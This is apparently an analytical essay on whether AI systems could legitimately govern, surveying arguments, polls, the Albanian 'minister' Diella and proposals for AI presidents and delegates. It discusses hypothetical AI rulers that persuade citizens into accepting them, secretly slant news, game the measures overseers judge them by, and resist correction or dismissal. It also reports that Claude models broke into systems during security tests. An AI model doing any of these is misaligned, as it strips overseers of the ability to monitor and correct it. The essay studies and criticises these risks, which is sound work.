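Donahue's own objection is that no form of epistocracy gives a people as a whole an adequate opportunity to develop a record of meaningful moral achievement. Suppose a country debates climate change for years and then votes for a high carbon tax, mostly for the benefit of people not yet born. Its citizens have done something admirable together. If an AI had imposed the same tax, emissions would have fallen just as much, but the citizens would only have complied. Individuals could still be generous or brave under AI rule, but their country would have no such decisions to its credit.

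Unlike most objections to AI rule, this one does not weaken as AI improves, because a wiser AI would not give the country's people any more to be proud of.

The objection works only if achievements can belong to a people and not only to its members. Estlund regards it as an open question whether groups are agents at all. He adds that even if they are, we would need a further argument to show that they matter morally in their own right. Donahue's idea could hold even if groups don't matter in this way, as long as the value of the achievements lay in the lives of individual citizens. Many people care about having helped bring about a reform, even if their part was small.

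The argument that people must govern themselves to have a moral record is harder to defend when their decisions lead to many deaths. Suppose that in an epidemic 2,000 people would die if the AI directed the response and 12,000 if parliament did. Parliament's errors would be honest, and its members might learn from them. But it would be very hard to tell the families of the additional 10,000 that their relatives died so that the country could have a moral record. The dead would have no share in whatever the country achieved later. It is also unclear whether the country would have achieved anything, since a response that leads to 10,000 avoidable deaths is closer to a moral failure.

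A people could also achieve something by giving up control. A parliament that handed over the epidemic response because it cared more about saving lives than about being in charge would have made an admirable decision. But if the arrangement became permanent, the decision could be made only once, and later generations would merely inherit it.

Donahue asks only for an adequate opportunity for moral achievement, which need not include every decision. A country could leave decisions about vaccines to an AI and still decide for itself how to treat refugees or prisoners. This makes his objection more plausible, but the decisions that offer the greatest moral achievements are often those in which mistakes do the most harm, so a people that kept only the harmless ones would achieve little. His argument gives a country a reason to keep some serious decisions and accept somewhat worse results, but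 it does not seem strong enough to justify thousands of deaths.

### Who else might lack a vote

Bentham's Bulldog wants AI systems to make most high-stakes decisions because he expects them to decide better, and he doubts that losing political power is such a serious wrong. He finds it plausible that democratic participation is valuable only for its results. He notes that citizens already leave most decisions to representatives, and that few people object that children cannot vote. He adds that nobody thinks people who know nothing about cancer must have a say in which treatments scientists develop, and that most voters know relatively little about what they are voting on.

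These examples support him less than he suggests, because the citizens keep some control. Voters can dismiss their representatives, and a legislature can cut off a research programme. He also argues that if taking power from people were a serious wrong, an AI with better moral judgment would realise this and leave them more room to decide. It might, but people would then be free only by its permission, like the slave with the kindly master. They would also depend on permission under his proposed compromise, in which humans keep control of the solar system and AIs direct resources everywhere else in the universe. AIs with that much power could take the solar system back at any time.

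His other reply is that refusing to hand over power could disenfranchise far more beings than doing so. He expects nearly all future minds to be digital, so if they have political rights, they will make nearly all the decisions. He argues that if there are very many digital minds, humans could stay in charge only by denying them those rights. He cites an estimate by Nick Bostrom that there could be a quadrillion times as many digital minds as humans, though he warns against taking the figure literally.

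This argument assumes that digital minds can be conscious, or can at least have interests that matter morally. Bentham's Bulldog thinks it works even if that is unlikely, because the numbers are so large. If there were a quadrillion digital minds per human and a 1% chance that they mattered, the expected number that mattered would be ten trillion per human. At one chance in a billion, it would still be a million. But if the conclusion is the same at one chance in a hundred and one in a billion, evidence about consciousness hardly affects it. With large enough numbers, the same method could justify almost any sacrifice for beings that might feel nothing.

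The argument also works only if moral status gives a being a claim to power. Animals can suffer, and most people think this gives them a claim to decent treatment, but not to a vote. Digital minds that could reason about politics would have a stronger claim to a vote than animals do, but this would not automatically mean one vote for each copy. If it did, a company could win an election by running another billion copies of its model.

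If digital minds have a claim to vote, a single AI that ruled alone would disenfranchise them along with everyone else. Their claim supports a democracy with digital citizens, in which an AI might hold office, but not permanent rule by the wisest mind. Bentham's Bulldog suggests political rights for AIs as one way of handing over power, but then their equal standing as citizens would justify their power. Their superior judgment would only be a reason to expect good results.

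His two replies also support each other less than they seem to. If only the quality of decisions matters, denying digital minds a vote does them no wrong in itself, and humans would only have to treat them well. If being denied a vote is a wrong in itself, it wrongs humans too, and that counts against AI rule. He could answer that the wrong to so many digital minds would be far greater. But most of those minds do not exist yet, and a country unsure what it would owe them could put off creating them until it knew.

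## What public acceptance of AI rule would prove

Suppose most citizens hear all these objections and still want the AI to govern, because they care more about fewer deaths and better schools than about who is in charge. A pollster finds that 80% of adults think the AI is entitled to rule. Their acceptance would make the country much easier to govern, whether or not the AI had any right to govern it.

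### Why rulers need acceptance

No government can force everyone at once. Suppose 10,000 firms owe the carbon tax and the tax office can pursue 500 of them a year. If 98% of the firms pay because they think they should, only 200 refuse, and the office can pursue them all. If 30% refuse because they no longer think the tax is rightful, the office can't pursue 2,500 of the 3,000 that year, and other firms will notice.

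Good performance may not be enough to win this cooperation. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, which uses "legitimacy" to mean acceptance, argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of public trust. Its main evidence is social media, which made it far easier to publish and organise, yet people came to question why a handful of companies should set the rules for speech. The comparison is imperfect because many people also thought the platforms did harm, which is a complaint about performance. But the paper also draws on research finding that people accept officials' decisions more readily, even unwelcome ones, when the officials explain their decisions clearly and treat people with respect.

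Distrust can also make a ruler's decisions less effective, as when fewer people take a vaccine because an AI chose it. On any theory that ties authority to results, an AI might therefore lack authority partly because nobody trusts it.

Acceptance does not create a right to rule. Imagine that a man with forged papers sits as a judge in a small town for ten years. He is fair, and everyone accepts his rulings. When the forgery comes to light, a higher court might let his old judgments stand because people have relied on them to sell houses and remarry, but it would not let him hear another case. Conversely, a government that won an honest election has a claim to rule even if half the country wrongly believes that it cheated.

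People have had some power over their rulers because rulers have needed their acceptance. In *These Parchment Barriers* (2026), Dean Ball cites David Hume's observation that rulers have only opinion to support them. Ball, who heads a team at OpenAI that studies the future of free societies, warns that autonomous weapons, automated offices and revenue from data centres could end this dependence. An AI that could audit all 10,000 firms and freeze their accounts would collect the carbon tax whatever the firms thought of it. Its approval rating might still be high, but a fall in that rating would not reduce its power.

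### An AI minister and an AI candidate

Nobody knows how people would respond to an AI that really governed them, because none has. The best-known AI system with a public title is Diella, in Albania. It began as a chatbot with a female avatar that helped people use e-Albania, the government's online portal. Prime Minister Edi Rama then named it minister of state for artificial intelligence in a cabinet that parliament approved on 18 September 2025. He gave it a role in public procurement, where the European Commission regularly reports irregularities. Parliament watched a recording of the avatar, in traditional dress, promising decisions free of favouritism and corruption.

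Diella has the title of minister but no building, staff or budget, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). AKSHI, the state's information technology agency, built and runs Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. The government never named anyone legally responsible for Diella's decisions, and the opposition Democratic Party has taken that question to the Constitutional Court.

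Diella may not yet have made any decisions to answer for. In September 2026 the head of Albania's procurement agency told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was "still in development" and that its technical specifications were barely finished. Meanwhile, prosecutors were investigating AKSHI, whose managers they suspect of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes. Its director is under house arrest. ABC Color notes that nothing suggests anyone used Diella in the scheme. But the people who run an AI official have interests of their own, so the case weakens the argument that an AI official is safe from corruption because it has none.

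By November 2026, Diella was mainly a better chatbot. 24 ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* describes a video in which the avatar presented a plan to centralise procurement. Citizens can now ask version 4.0 for a document in ordinary language, and it finds the right service and helps them complete the request. The video gave a figure of about 20,000 interactions a day and described Diella's task in procurement as contributing to the reform. That level of use shows that Albanians find the service useful, but getting a certificate from a chatbot does not mean accepting it as a ruler.

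The American case was more ambitious but got less far in practice. Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, in 2024 and promised to let a bot called VIC, short for Virtual Integrated Citizen, make the decisions. According to Inoue's *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence* (2026), he built it with his paid ChatGPT subscription. During the campaign, OpenAI took action against the bot under its rules on political campaigning, so a company had some power over whether the bot could function at all. Miller lost and went on to found the Rational Governance Alliance, which wants to give AI systems direct responsibility for governing decisions.

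If Miller had won, he would have been the legal mayor and VIC his adviser, and he could have broken his promise on his first day. If he had kept it, Cheyenne would have handed over decisions on a small scale, with a human signature on every document and the city council and courts still able to intervene. Neither VIC nor Diella came close to being a final decision-maker, and neither is known to have made a binding public decision alone. Miller's defeat also reveals little about what voters would think of a superior AI, since they were choosing between ordinary politicians and a little-known candidate with a 2024 chatbot.

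### What people tell pollsters

Surveys reach more people than these two cases, but the answers depend heavily on the question. In January 2021, researchers at IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries how they would feel about replacing some members of their national parliament with an AI that had access to their data. Among Europeans, 51% were in favour. Support reached 66% in Spain and 75% in China, while 69% of British respondents and 60% of Americans were against. The survey averaged about 250 people per country, so each national figure could easily be off by six percentage points.

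Two years earlier, the same university had asked roughly 2,500 Europeans whether they favoured letting an AI make important decisions about running their country, and only 25% did. Support may have grown, but the difference in wording could explain much of the gap. Human members can outvote an AI that holds some of the seats in a parliament, but not one that makes the important decisions itself. The 2021 proposal also meant fewer politicians, which some respondents probably wanted anyway.

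In an experiment published in 2020, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich distinguished more carefully between an AI that shares power and one that holds it alone. They asked 572 people to judge European Union decisions made by politicians alone, by an AI alone, or by the two together. People considered the existing arrangement, in which politicians decide alone, the most open to citizens' participation. They rated politicians working with an AI no worse than politicians alone on how decisions were made and what came of them. They tended to regard an AI that decided alone as illegitimate.

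The same pattern appears outside politics. In December 2022 the Pew Research Center asked 11,004 American adults about AI in hiring. It found that 41% opposed employers using AI to review applications, while 71% opposed letting AI make the final decision. Reviewing applications is close to giving advice, whereas the final decision binds the applicant. Hiring differs from government, however, in that a rejected applicant can apply elsewhere.

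These answers are also old. Most of the respondents had never talked to a capable AI system, and people who now consult one every day might be more or less accepting. A better survey would describe one decision, such as setting a carbon tax, and vary only the AI's power over it. Some respondents would read that the AI recommends a rate and a minister chooses, others that the AI sets the rate and parliament can reverse it, and the rest that the AI sets the rate and nobody can reverse it. Only the last version would measure acceptance of an AI as final decision-maker.

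Even that survey would measure what people want, which is slightly different from what they accept. A Spaniard could want an AI to have seats in parliament without thinking that any AI is entitled to them now.

### The dispute of November 2026

The argument among AI developers about handing over power became public in late 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios on 25 November that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that, in many cases, humanity should safely hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. Supporters compare government to driving. They argue that people should drive much less once self-driving cars are clearly safer, and that once an AI prevents disasters better than any person, refusing to let it do so looks irrational or even wrong.

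The report relies on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, and it does not establish how many employees hold the view. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Mills also cited an old company slide, revealed in a lawsuit, that contained the phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box". The newsletter Obsolete attributes the slide to Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, and reports that the phrase appeared in brackets inside a question about the company's vision for a better world in five, ten or fifteen years. Mills describes the slide as part of a product vision, whereas Zvi places it in a 2023 presentation about the company's safety policy and doubts that the company formally approved it. The phrase could be a sincere hope, a joke, or a provocative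 way to start a discussion. The image is also odd, because a god that rules people probably isn't under their control, as one kept in a box would be.

In his denial, issued the same day and reproduced in full by NDTV Profit, Amodei opposes turning government over to AI but has mixed views about automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. This fits his earlier remarks fairly well. He told the New York Times in February that people would want to turn "life-critical" cases over to AI, but he has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

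The distinction is clear for cars but less clear for the state, where buying a country's vaccines is both a specific, life-critical task and a use of public power over everyone who needs one. A government could automate a hundred such tasks, each for good reasons, and leave ministers with little to decide. Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) mentions, as one possibility, an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to their judgment of what is worth rewarding in people. The essay suggests that the criteria could come from human values, but deciding who gets what is a large part of government.

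Three days before the Axios report, Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, published a post rejecting a "handover" of society to AI. Common Dreams describes the post as an implicit response to an Anthropic mathematician's announcement of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found while working with Claude. Wang wanted the industry to leave its "default path" and build technology that gives all humans more agency. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang didn't say Meta would slow down or ask governments to step in. Sam Altman of OpenAI also said that month he wanted people to have agency over the future.

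In his statement, Amodei accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products as Anthropic. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, notes that he spoke a week after Anthropic's shares began trading, so he too had commercial reasons to reassure the public. The executives' statements show that none of them wants to be seen to favour AI rule, but they are weaker evidence of what their companies' products will lead to.

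Ball offers a less personal explanation. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay he adapted from a lecture at Harvard, describes a hypothetical company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people can. If human managers only slow the company down, competition will push them to hand over control, and the same could happen across the economy. Ball thinks many people in the field quietly expect human primacy to end this way. He told Axios that some, but not all, of them think it would be good.

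People can expect AI to rule without accepting its rule. An engineer who thinks AI will end up in charge, and sees no way to prevent it, may go along with it and still believe that it has no right to her obedience. A poll that asked whether AI would run the world by 2040 would put her in the same group as people who welcome the prospect.

Obsolete argues that the public never agreed to the project. It says a truly democratic process would begin by asking people whether to build such machines, but the companies have only asked how they would adjust them. For example, Anthropic once worked with a nonprofit to consult about 1,000 Americans on Claude's constitution, but the company decided what to do with the answers. Even if that objection fails, agreement among AI developers would show only that the people who make the ruler accept it, and the cement workers and hospital managers would still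 have to be asked.

### When the ruler produces the acceptance

The 80% in the imaginary poll might have been persuaded by the AI itself. The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that a state must offer each person it rules a justification of its power, and that the ability to coerce people is not a justification. He added in the posthumous collection *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005) that people's acceptance of a justification doesn't count if the coercive power being justified produced it. If a king's priests teach every child that God chose the king, and his soldiers silence anyone who teaches otherwise, the children's belief doesn't support his claim to rule.

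Talking to people isn't coercion, so the principle does not automatically cover an AI that argues for its own rule. A belief also isn't worthless just because a government influenced it. Democracies teach children to respect elections, and few people think this makes the children's respect meaningless. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Williams suggested a more discriminating test, which is whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it.

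Suppose two citizens both think the AI is entitled to rule. One has read its argument and checked its infection figures against those of independent hospitals. She could learn everything about how she reached her view without becoming less confident in it. The other gets his news from an assistant that the AI controls, which for years has left out most of the AI's failures. He would feel cheated if he found out. A poll would count both as supporters, but only her support gives other people a reason to think well of the AI.

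Persuasion can make public approval weaker evidence that an AI is good. Suppose that, judged on their records, a good AI would win 80% public approval and a bad one 30%. A poll showing 80% would then be strong evidence that the AI was good. But if the bad AI could raise its approval to 80% through persuasion, the poll would be no evidence, since either AI would get the same result.

Experiments suggest that AI systems are persuasive enough for this to matter. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested 2,190 Americans in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). When a chatbot argued with participants against a conspiracy theory they believed, their belief in it fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

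Persuasion can also be secret, as with the man's dishonest assistant, and then even a small effect could matter. If such an assistant moved its users' opinions by one percentage point every eight weeks, the shift would add up to 6.5 points in a year, enough to decide a close vote.

Open persuasion is harder to judge. People who know that a chatbot is trying to convince them can look for the other side's case, and they may change their minds because the chatbot's arguments are good. But suppose one open conversation with each citizen raised the bad AI's approval from 30% to 55%. The AI could hold all these conversations in an afternoon, and an opponent would need their own AI to reply to each citizen individually.

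A poll showing public support for AI rule would be better evidence of its legitimacy if people had formed their views while the AI was still an adviser, and if independent newspapers and rival AI systems had been free to criticize its record. The evidence would be stronger still if support persisted among people who had heard the best case against the AI from someone it did not control. The Oversight Committee in AI 2027 seems to have heard only the AI's side, so its approval is very weak evidence.

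## Electing an AI and keeping the power to remove it

A law might give an AI the right to set a carbon tax, though neither skill at setting one nor a favourable poll does. Democracies already let unelected people make binding decisions. A company that loses in court has to pay, even though no voter chose the judge. If parliament can give that kind of authority to judges and central bankers, perhaps it can also give it to an AI.

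### What makes a central bank acceptable

A central bank's legal mandate, usually to keep inflation near a target, also limits what it can do. It may change interest rates but not income tax. Legislators monitor the bank and can replace its governor or change the law. Rost cites Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, who thinks that giving power to an independent agency is legitimate only if the agency has a clear and limited mandate, works openly and faces explicit constraints.

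Parliament could give a mandate to an AI as easily as to a bank. The mandate would give the AI legitimate authority, which capability alone does not, because firms would owe the tax to an office that parliament had created.

Limits on what an AI may decide are easier to write than to apply. Suppose the law lets the AI buy vaccines but not run public health, and the AI concludes that a new vaccine will work only if schools close for a week while children receive it. Someone has to decide whether closing schools is part of buying vaccines. Judges can follow the economists on both sides of a dispute over a bank's powers, but an AI might argue for its own powers better than anyone who opposed it.

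Monitoring suffers most. Rost points out that the AI would understand the legislators far better than they understood it, which could reverse the usual relationship. It could predict which figures they would judge it by and influence those figures. If parliament counted deaths in the first year, for example, the AI could choose vaccines that protected people well for twelve months and badly afterwards. Judging whether a measure is good may take the same skill that the overseers lack. Parliament could partly protect itself by using simple measures over long periods, such as deaths over ten years, and changing them without notice.

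Rost says that replacing personnel has no equivalent when the agent is not a person. A ministry can switch AI models more easily than it can sack a central bank governor, but finding a suitable replacement can be harder. When a governor leaves, the deputies know how to run the bank, and plenty of economists outside it could do the job. A ministry that let its own experts go years ago, and knows of only one company whose systems are good enough, can only replace the AI with a similar model from that company.

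A defender of AI rule might answer that many countries do not let politicians dismiss judges for their rulings, and few people think those judges lack authority. But judges grow old, and elected politicians often help choose their successors. Judges need police and officials to enforce their rulings, and legislators can change the law or even the constitution. An AI that never retired and ran the offices that enforced its decisions would have a judge's security without these limits.

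Some theories of authority don't require an election. Rost mentions Evan Fox-Decent's view that a state's authority comes from its duty to act in its people's interests, as a trustee must. On this view, citizens would not have to choose the AI, but they would still need to be able to end its rule.

### AI soldiers and an AI president

In a post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes five arrangements in which aligned AIs hold power, from the weakest to the strongest. The weakest is meant to protect democracy from human beings. Once armies consist of AIs, he argues, they have to take orders from someone. If they obey the president, the president can stage a coup. If the president, the Speaker of the House and the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve each order, they can seize power together. A majority of voters could approve every order with private digital keys, but he doubts that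 any country would try this. He would instead train the AI soldiers to be loyal to democracy itself.

Elected politicians would still make the laws. The AI soldiers would only judge whether a democratic army should obey an order, and whoever approved their training would authorise them to do this. Nobody could have the power to override a refusal, because they could use it to order a coup. The soldiers would therefore have final authority over whether the government was still a democracy, though this would not be hard synthocracy on taxes or vaccines.

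Alexander calls the proposal "Kemalist AI", presumably after the Turkish army, which saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's republic. That army overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980, so the comparison is not reassuring. Soldiers who may only refuse illegal orders are much safer than soldiers who may also arrest the person giving them, and the law would have to specify which kind it was creating. Alexander replies that countries already depend on what their soldiers believe, although he concedes that the AI version would be more final. Human soldiers also disagree about which orders to refuse, whereas copies of one model might all do the same thing.

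The idea may not stay hypothetical for long. According to Mills, Dario Amodei told CBS in February that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their enemies used them first.

Alexander's next arrangement requires only a constitutional amendment that lets an AI stand for president. Voters would authorise the AI directly and could vote it out four years later. Congress could impeach it, and courts could strike down its orders. This is hard synthocracy exercised through a public office. Since the AI's authority would come from its election, citizens who voted for someone else would be as obliged to obey its lawful orders as those of any other president.

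Alexander calls his ideal candidate "Claude 10" and expects people to resist the example by assuming the AI must be secretly evil. But even if the candidate is as good as he says, a company could retrain it overnight or replace it with the next version, whereas a human president remains the same person for four years. If Claude 10 became Claude 11 halfway through the term, the country would have a president nobody had voted for. The amendment would have to specify exactly what voters were electing, including the trained model and its standing instructions, and who could change either.

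The next election would be harder still. Besides the usual advantages of an incumbent, an AI president could talk to all the voters at once and might be far more persuasive than its challengers. Limiting it to one term would be a better safeguard than trusting it to restrain its own campaigning.

### A parliament with one AI for each citizen

Alexander's third arrangement, the "Parliament of Angels", is meant for direct democracies, where voters have no time to read bills. He says that in California, where citizens vote on many laws themselves, interest groups try to trick voters with bills such as an "End Homelessness Act" that spends one cent on homelessness and $10 billion on the group. He would give each citizen an AI that negotiated and voted as she would if she were cleverer, better informed and willing to spend thousands of hours on the work. She could train it by writing essays, answering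 a questionnaire, or naming a favourite pundit and the points on which she disagrees. She could always overrule it and vote herself.

In *One Person, One Bot*, Lavi (2025) proposes nearly the same thing. Each citizen has an AI delegate, decides how much freedom to give it and can step in on any question. The main difference is that Lavi's delegate reflects its owner's actual opinions and preferences, while Alexander's follows the opinions its owner would have if she knew more. However, Lavi also compares the delegate to a lawyer who brings expertise to the job.

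Suppose the man who drives long distances to work opposes the carbon tax, but his delegate concludes that he would support it if he studied the evidence. Alexander's version would vote for the tax, while Lavi's would probably vote against it. Alexander's version might produce better laws. But the man could fairly complain that his own representative had voted against his wishes, and rulers with no mandate have often claimed that their subjects would agree if they understood.

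Both versions meet the definition of hard synthocracy, since a law could pass without any human reading it. But they differ greatly from rule by a superior being, because every citizen authorises one delegate, can overrule it, and has an equal share of power.

The right to overrule a delegate might matter less than it seems. Suppose 40 million delegates vote on a bill, and it should fail by 20.8 million votes to 19.2 million. Half the delegates run on the same model, and a flaw in that model makes one in twenty of them vote yes instead of no. That moves a million votes, so the bill passes by 20.2 million to 19.8 million. To reverse the result, more than 200,000 owners would have to notice their delegates' mistakes and vote no themselves.

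Lavi recognises that the delegates could be manipulated, because they would get much of their information from digital media, and suggests that citizens might choose their delegates' sources. A constitution that was hard to change would protect basic principles from sudden swings of opinion. Lavi worries most that only people in power could set the system up, and it would take their power away. Lavi answers with a version of Pascal's wager, arguing that nobody will adopt the system unless somebody develops it, so even a slight chance of success is worth the effort. That is a good reason to do the research, but it gives no assurance that the people who built the delegates would give up control of them.

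Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that no such reading of the public's will should bind people, because the collective will does not exist apart from the procedure for finding it. What people want depends on how they are asked and on whether they have had to think about other people's views. AI summaries of opinion can suggest possible directions for a country but should not decide which one it takes. They mention Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise*, in which a computer interviews a single "voter of the year" and then decides who will run the country. A parliament of delegates would be much fairer, since everyone would have a vote in it. But if the delegates did all the negotiating, their owners might never argue with one another, and a delegate trained on last year's essay could only estimate how talking with the neighbours would have changed its owner's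 opinions.

Alexander calls his strongest arrangement "God". Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes him as saying that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. This would be hard synthocracy without limits, authorised only by whoever gave the instruction, and nobody could be sure of being able to withdraw that authorisation. Teslo finds it hard to see how most of humanity would have consented. Even a unanimous vote would only weakly answer this objection, because people born later would have had no part in it and could not reverse it.

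### Rost's six tests

Rost applies six tests to the limited, renewable office that a constitution might give a superior AI. A proposal that fails any one of them is inadequate. Rost first tries each test on an existing institution, and assumes throughout that the AI at least tries to do its job.

| Requirement | What it asks | Existing case | Result for the AI office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Sentencing software | Fails, and needs new theory |
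| Accountability | Can overseers see what it does, question it and penalise it? | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| Correction | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | Can people contest and control what it does? | European Commission | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Limited scope | Does it do only what lower levels of government cannot? | Objections by national parliaments in the EU | Fails, but better design might help |
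| Resilience | Can the country cope if it breaks down? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails, but better design might help |

The office fails to stay limited in scope because there is always a case for giving one more power to an AI that is better at almost everything. Legislatures impressed by its results might give it new subjects one at a time, each by a proper vote. In a crisis it might exceed its mandate, and people might approve afterwards because its actions had worked. Subjects also overlap, as vaccines and school closures do. Rost suggests that a constitution could make it hard to delegate new powers, set rules for emergencies in advance and let an independent body settle disputes about the boundaries between subjects.

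A right to object would not be enough. If enough national parliaments object to a proposal within eight weeks, the European Commission must review it, but may then keep it. When twelve parliaments objected to a draft law on collective action in 2012, the Commission withdrew it, but said it did so because the draft lacked support among member governments.

Relying on one AI isn't resilient because it gives a country a single point of failure. Several AIs with different aims, checking one another, might solve this. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) goes further and proposes treating some AI systems as a fourth power in society, alongside people, the state and companies, with checks and balances among all four.

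The other two failures come from the gap in ability, so Rost thinks no redesign of the office can fix them. But Rost concedes that the verdict on legitimacy would change if the AI's reasoning turned out to be merely hidden. Both verdicts are also weaker where people can check the AI's answers and switch off its computers.

Legitimacy, accountability and non-domination would also tend to fail together, because all three depend on people's ability to evaluate the AI's decisions. This could let many more abuses of power go undetected. Suppose an audit, a parliamentary inquiry and a court each catch 80% of abuses. If they work independently, all three miss an abuse in 0.2³, or 0.8%, of cases. Now suppose instead that investigators can understand what the AI did in only 80% of cases, and that all three checks succeed in those cases and fail in the rest. Each check would look just as effective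 when examined alone, but all three would now miss the same 20% of abuses, 25 times as many as before.

An expiry date would help to check an AI's power without requiring anyone to understand the AI, provided that the AI stops when the date arrives. Rome relied on a similar rule, which let one man hold full power for up to six months in an emergency, to preserve the constitution but not to change it. Cincinnatus became dictator in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once. Rost attributes the system's success to the dictator's limited advantage over other Romans, his place in their society and the consequences he would face if he refused to step down. Those conditions did not last, and Sulla and Julius Caesar both later held the office without the six-month limit.

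Rost sees few ways to make a far more capable AI as reliable as Cincinnatus. The AI might sincerely value accepting limits, but that would mean people had already solved alignment. Engineers might build limits that no amount of intelligence could get around, though nobody has shown how. The AI might conclude that it should accept correction because people's trust would help it govern. Or it might be unable to resist correction, which Rost thinks contradicts the assumption that it is far more capable than people.

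Rost dismisses that last possibility too quickly, because a ministry can keep even a brilliant AI that chooses vaccines away from payment systems, weapons and the controls of the computers it runs on. This precaution can fail, since Claude models have broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. That risk gives a country a reason to buy no more capability than the job requires.

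### When nobody feels qualified to object

An elected AI could stay in power without resisting dismissal if nobody ever tried to dismiss it. Some critics of AI rule warn that authorisation becomes unconditional once nobody feels qualified to contradict the ruler, and Rost likewise thinks democratic approval would become nominal.

An elected AI could end up with permanent power without anyone behaving foolishly. Suppose a member of parliament has disagreed with the system about 100 decisions whose results are now known, and the system was right about 97 of them. When its mandate comes up for renewal, she thinks its latest choice is a mistake. Judging by the record, there is only about a 3% chance that she is right, so she votes to renew. If her colleagues and their successors reason the same way, the system stays in power permanently, even though none of them ever decided that it should.

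She mistakenly treats renewal as a question of whether she or the system is right. Voters can dismiss a government without proving that it made a mistake. The American constitution bars anyone from winning a third presidential election, however well they have governed. If an AI's mandate ended in the same way, nobody would have to feel cleverer than the AI to end its rule. Members of parliament would still need to know what powers they were granting, but they wouldn't need to be able to follow every decision. However, a country would sometimes retire a good system and get a worse one.

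### Who chooses the ruler's values

When parliament authorises an AI to pursue certain aims, someone has to build those aims into the AI, and much of the authority can pass to that person.

Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow a constitution the company wrote. Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, thinks this method lets people see and debate a model's principles, but objects that a private company is in effect asking everyone to trust it with political choices. Abiri proposes that the public draft the constitution through hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations. Developers would have to use it in training every frontier model in the country, including those run by private companies.

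Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean the belief that someone exercises power rightfully, so the proposal aims mainly at acceptance. But it could also strengthen an AI's right to rule, because firms would owe a tax based on values they had a say in choosing.

Abiri openly assumes that training can make a model follow a constitution written by the public. If it can't, the trainers, rather than the public, will have shaped the ruler. Even successful training can leave the trainers to decide what the constitution's terms mean. Suppose it tells the AI to give "fair weight" to people not yet born, and the trainers illustrate this with thousands of examples of fair decisions. If their examples imply a discount rate of 1%, damage of £143 in fifty years justifies a tax of £87 today. If another team's examples imply 3%, the same damage justifies a tax of about £33, and the public would not have voted for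 either figure.

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, distinguish how to make a model follow a given set of values from which values to give it. People often confuse these two problems. Either philosophers or the whole public could write a model's constitution or supply the human ratings that many companies use in training, so training a model on human feedback does not by itself make it democratic.

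Steingrüber and Baum think that when an AI's values stop people from doing what they want, the people who chose those values are coercing them through the AI. If an AI shopping assistant refuses to buy meat, this isn't coercion as long as the customer can easily use another assistant or go to the shop herself, which is one reason they want safeguards against AI monopolies. People governed by an AI would have no such alternative, because a firm that dislikes the values behind the £87 tax can't choose to pay the rate another AI would set. Whoever chose the ruling AI's values would therefore be coercing everyone, and would need to justify it.

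Letting the public choose might make an AI's authority legitimate, but Steingrüber and Baum see two problems. The rules of the vote need their own justification, and some people may reasonably reject them. People with very different outlooks may also agree on so little that somebody else has to decide the rest. Every democracy faces the first problem, and parliaments still make laws. The second is more serious here, because the AI's trainers would probably decide the rest.

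Experts could try to justify their choice with a rule for acting under moral uncertainty, which scores each option by every moral view and weights the views by how likely they are to be right. Suppose the experts give a 70% chance to a view favouring people alive today and 30% to one favouring future generations. A £60 tax scores 10 on the first view and 0 on the second, while a £110 tax scores 4 and 20. The expected scores are 7 for the lower tax and 8.8 for the higher, so the experts choose £110. If they had put the first view at 80%, the expected scores would have been 8 and 7.2, and they would have chosen £60. No experiment can show whether 70% or 80% is right, so the experts' judgement about that number decides the tax.

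Steingrüber and Baum suggest combining expert judgment with public participation. For the carbon tax, parliament could hear from experts and then vote on the discount rate, and the trainers would have to show that the model used that rate.

A reader commenting on Bentham's Bulldog's essay in Forethought's newsletter warned that putting AIs in office could let the states and companies that control them capture every institution, because those owners can rewrite an AI completely, which nobody can yet do to a human being. The reader thought a conspiracy could manipulate a whole parliament of models in the same way. The power to remove an AI therefore has to cover its trainers too, because a parliament that dismisses a model changes very little if it then has to buy a successor with the same values from the same company.

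### Conditions for handing over power

Bentham's Bulldog would hand over most decisions only after the AIs had met six conditions:

- strong evidence that they have no hidden aims, either from good behaviour when they could have misbehaved or from research into their inner workings;
- skill at moral philosophy, which surveys of professional philosophers could help to assess;
- willingness to revise their values for good reasons, without locking them in;
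- stable and consistent preferences, which he thinks current models lack;
- enough intelligence for the decisions in question, with most decisions waiting until the AIs are immensely superior to people;
- a good record in less important work, such as running a company, and then a period in which people make most major decisions in consultation with AI.

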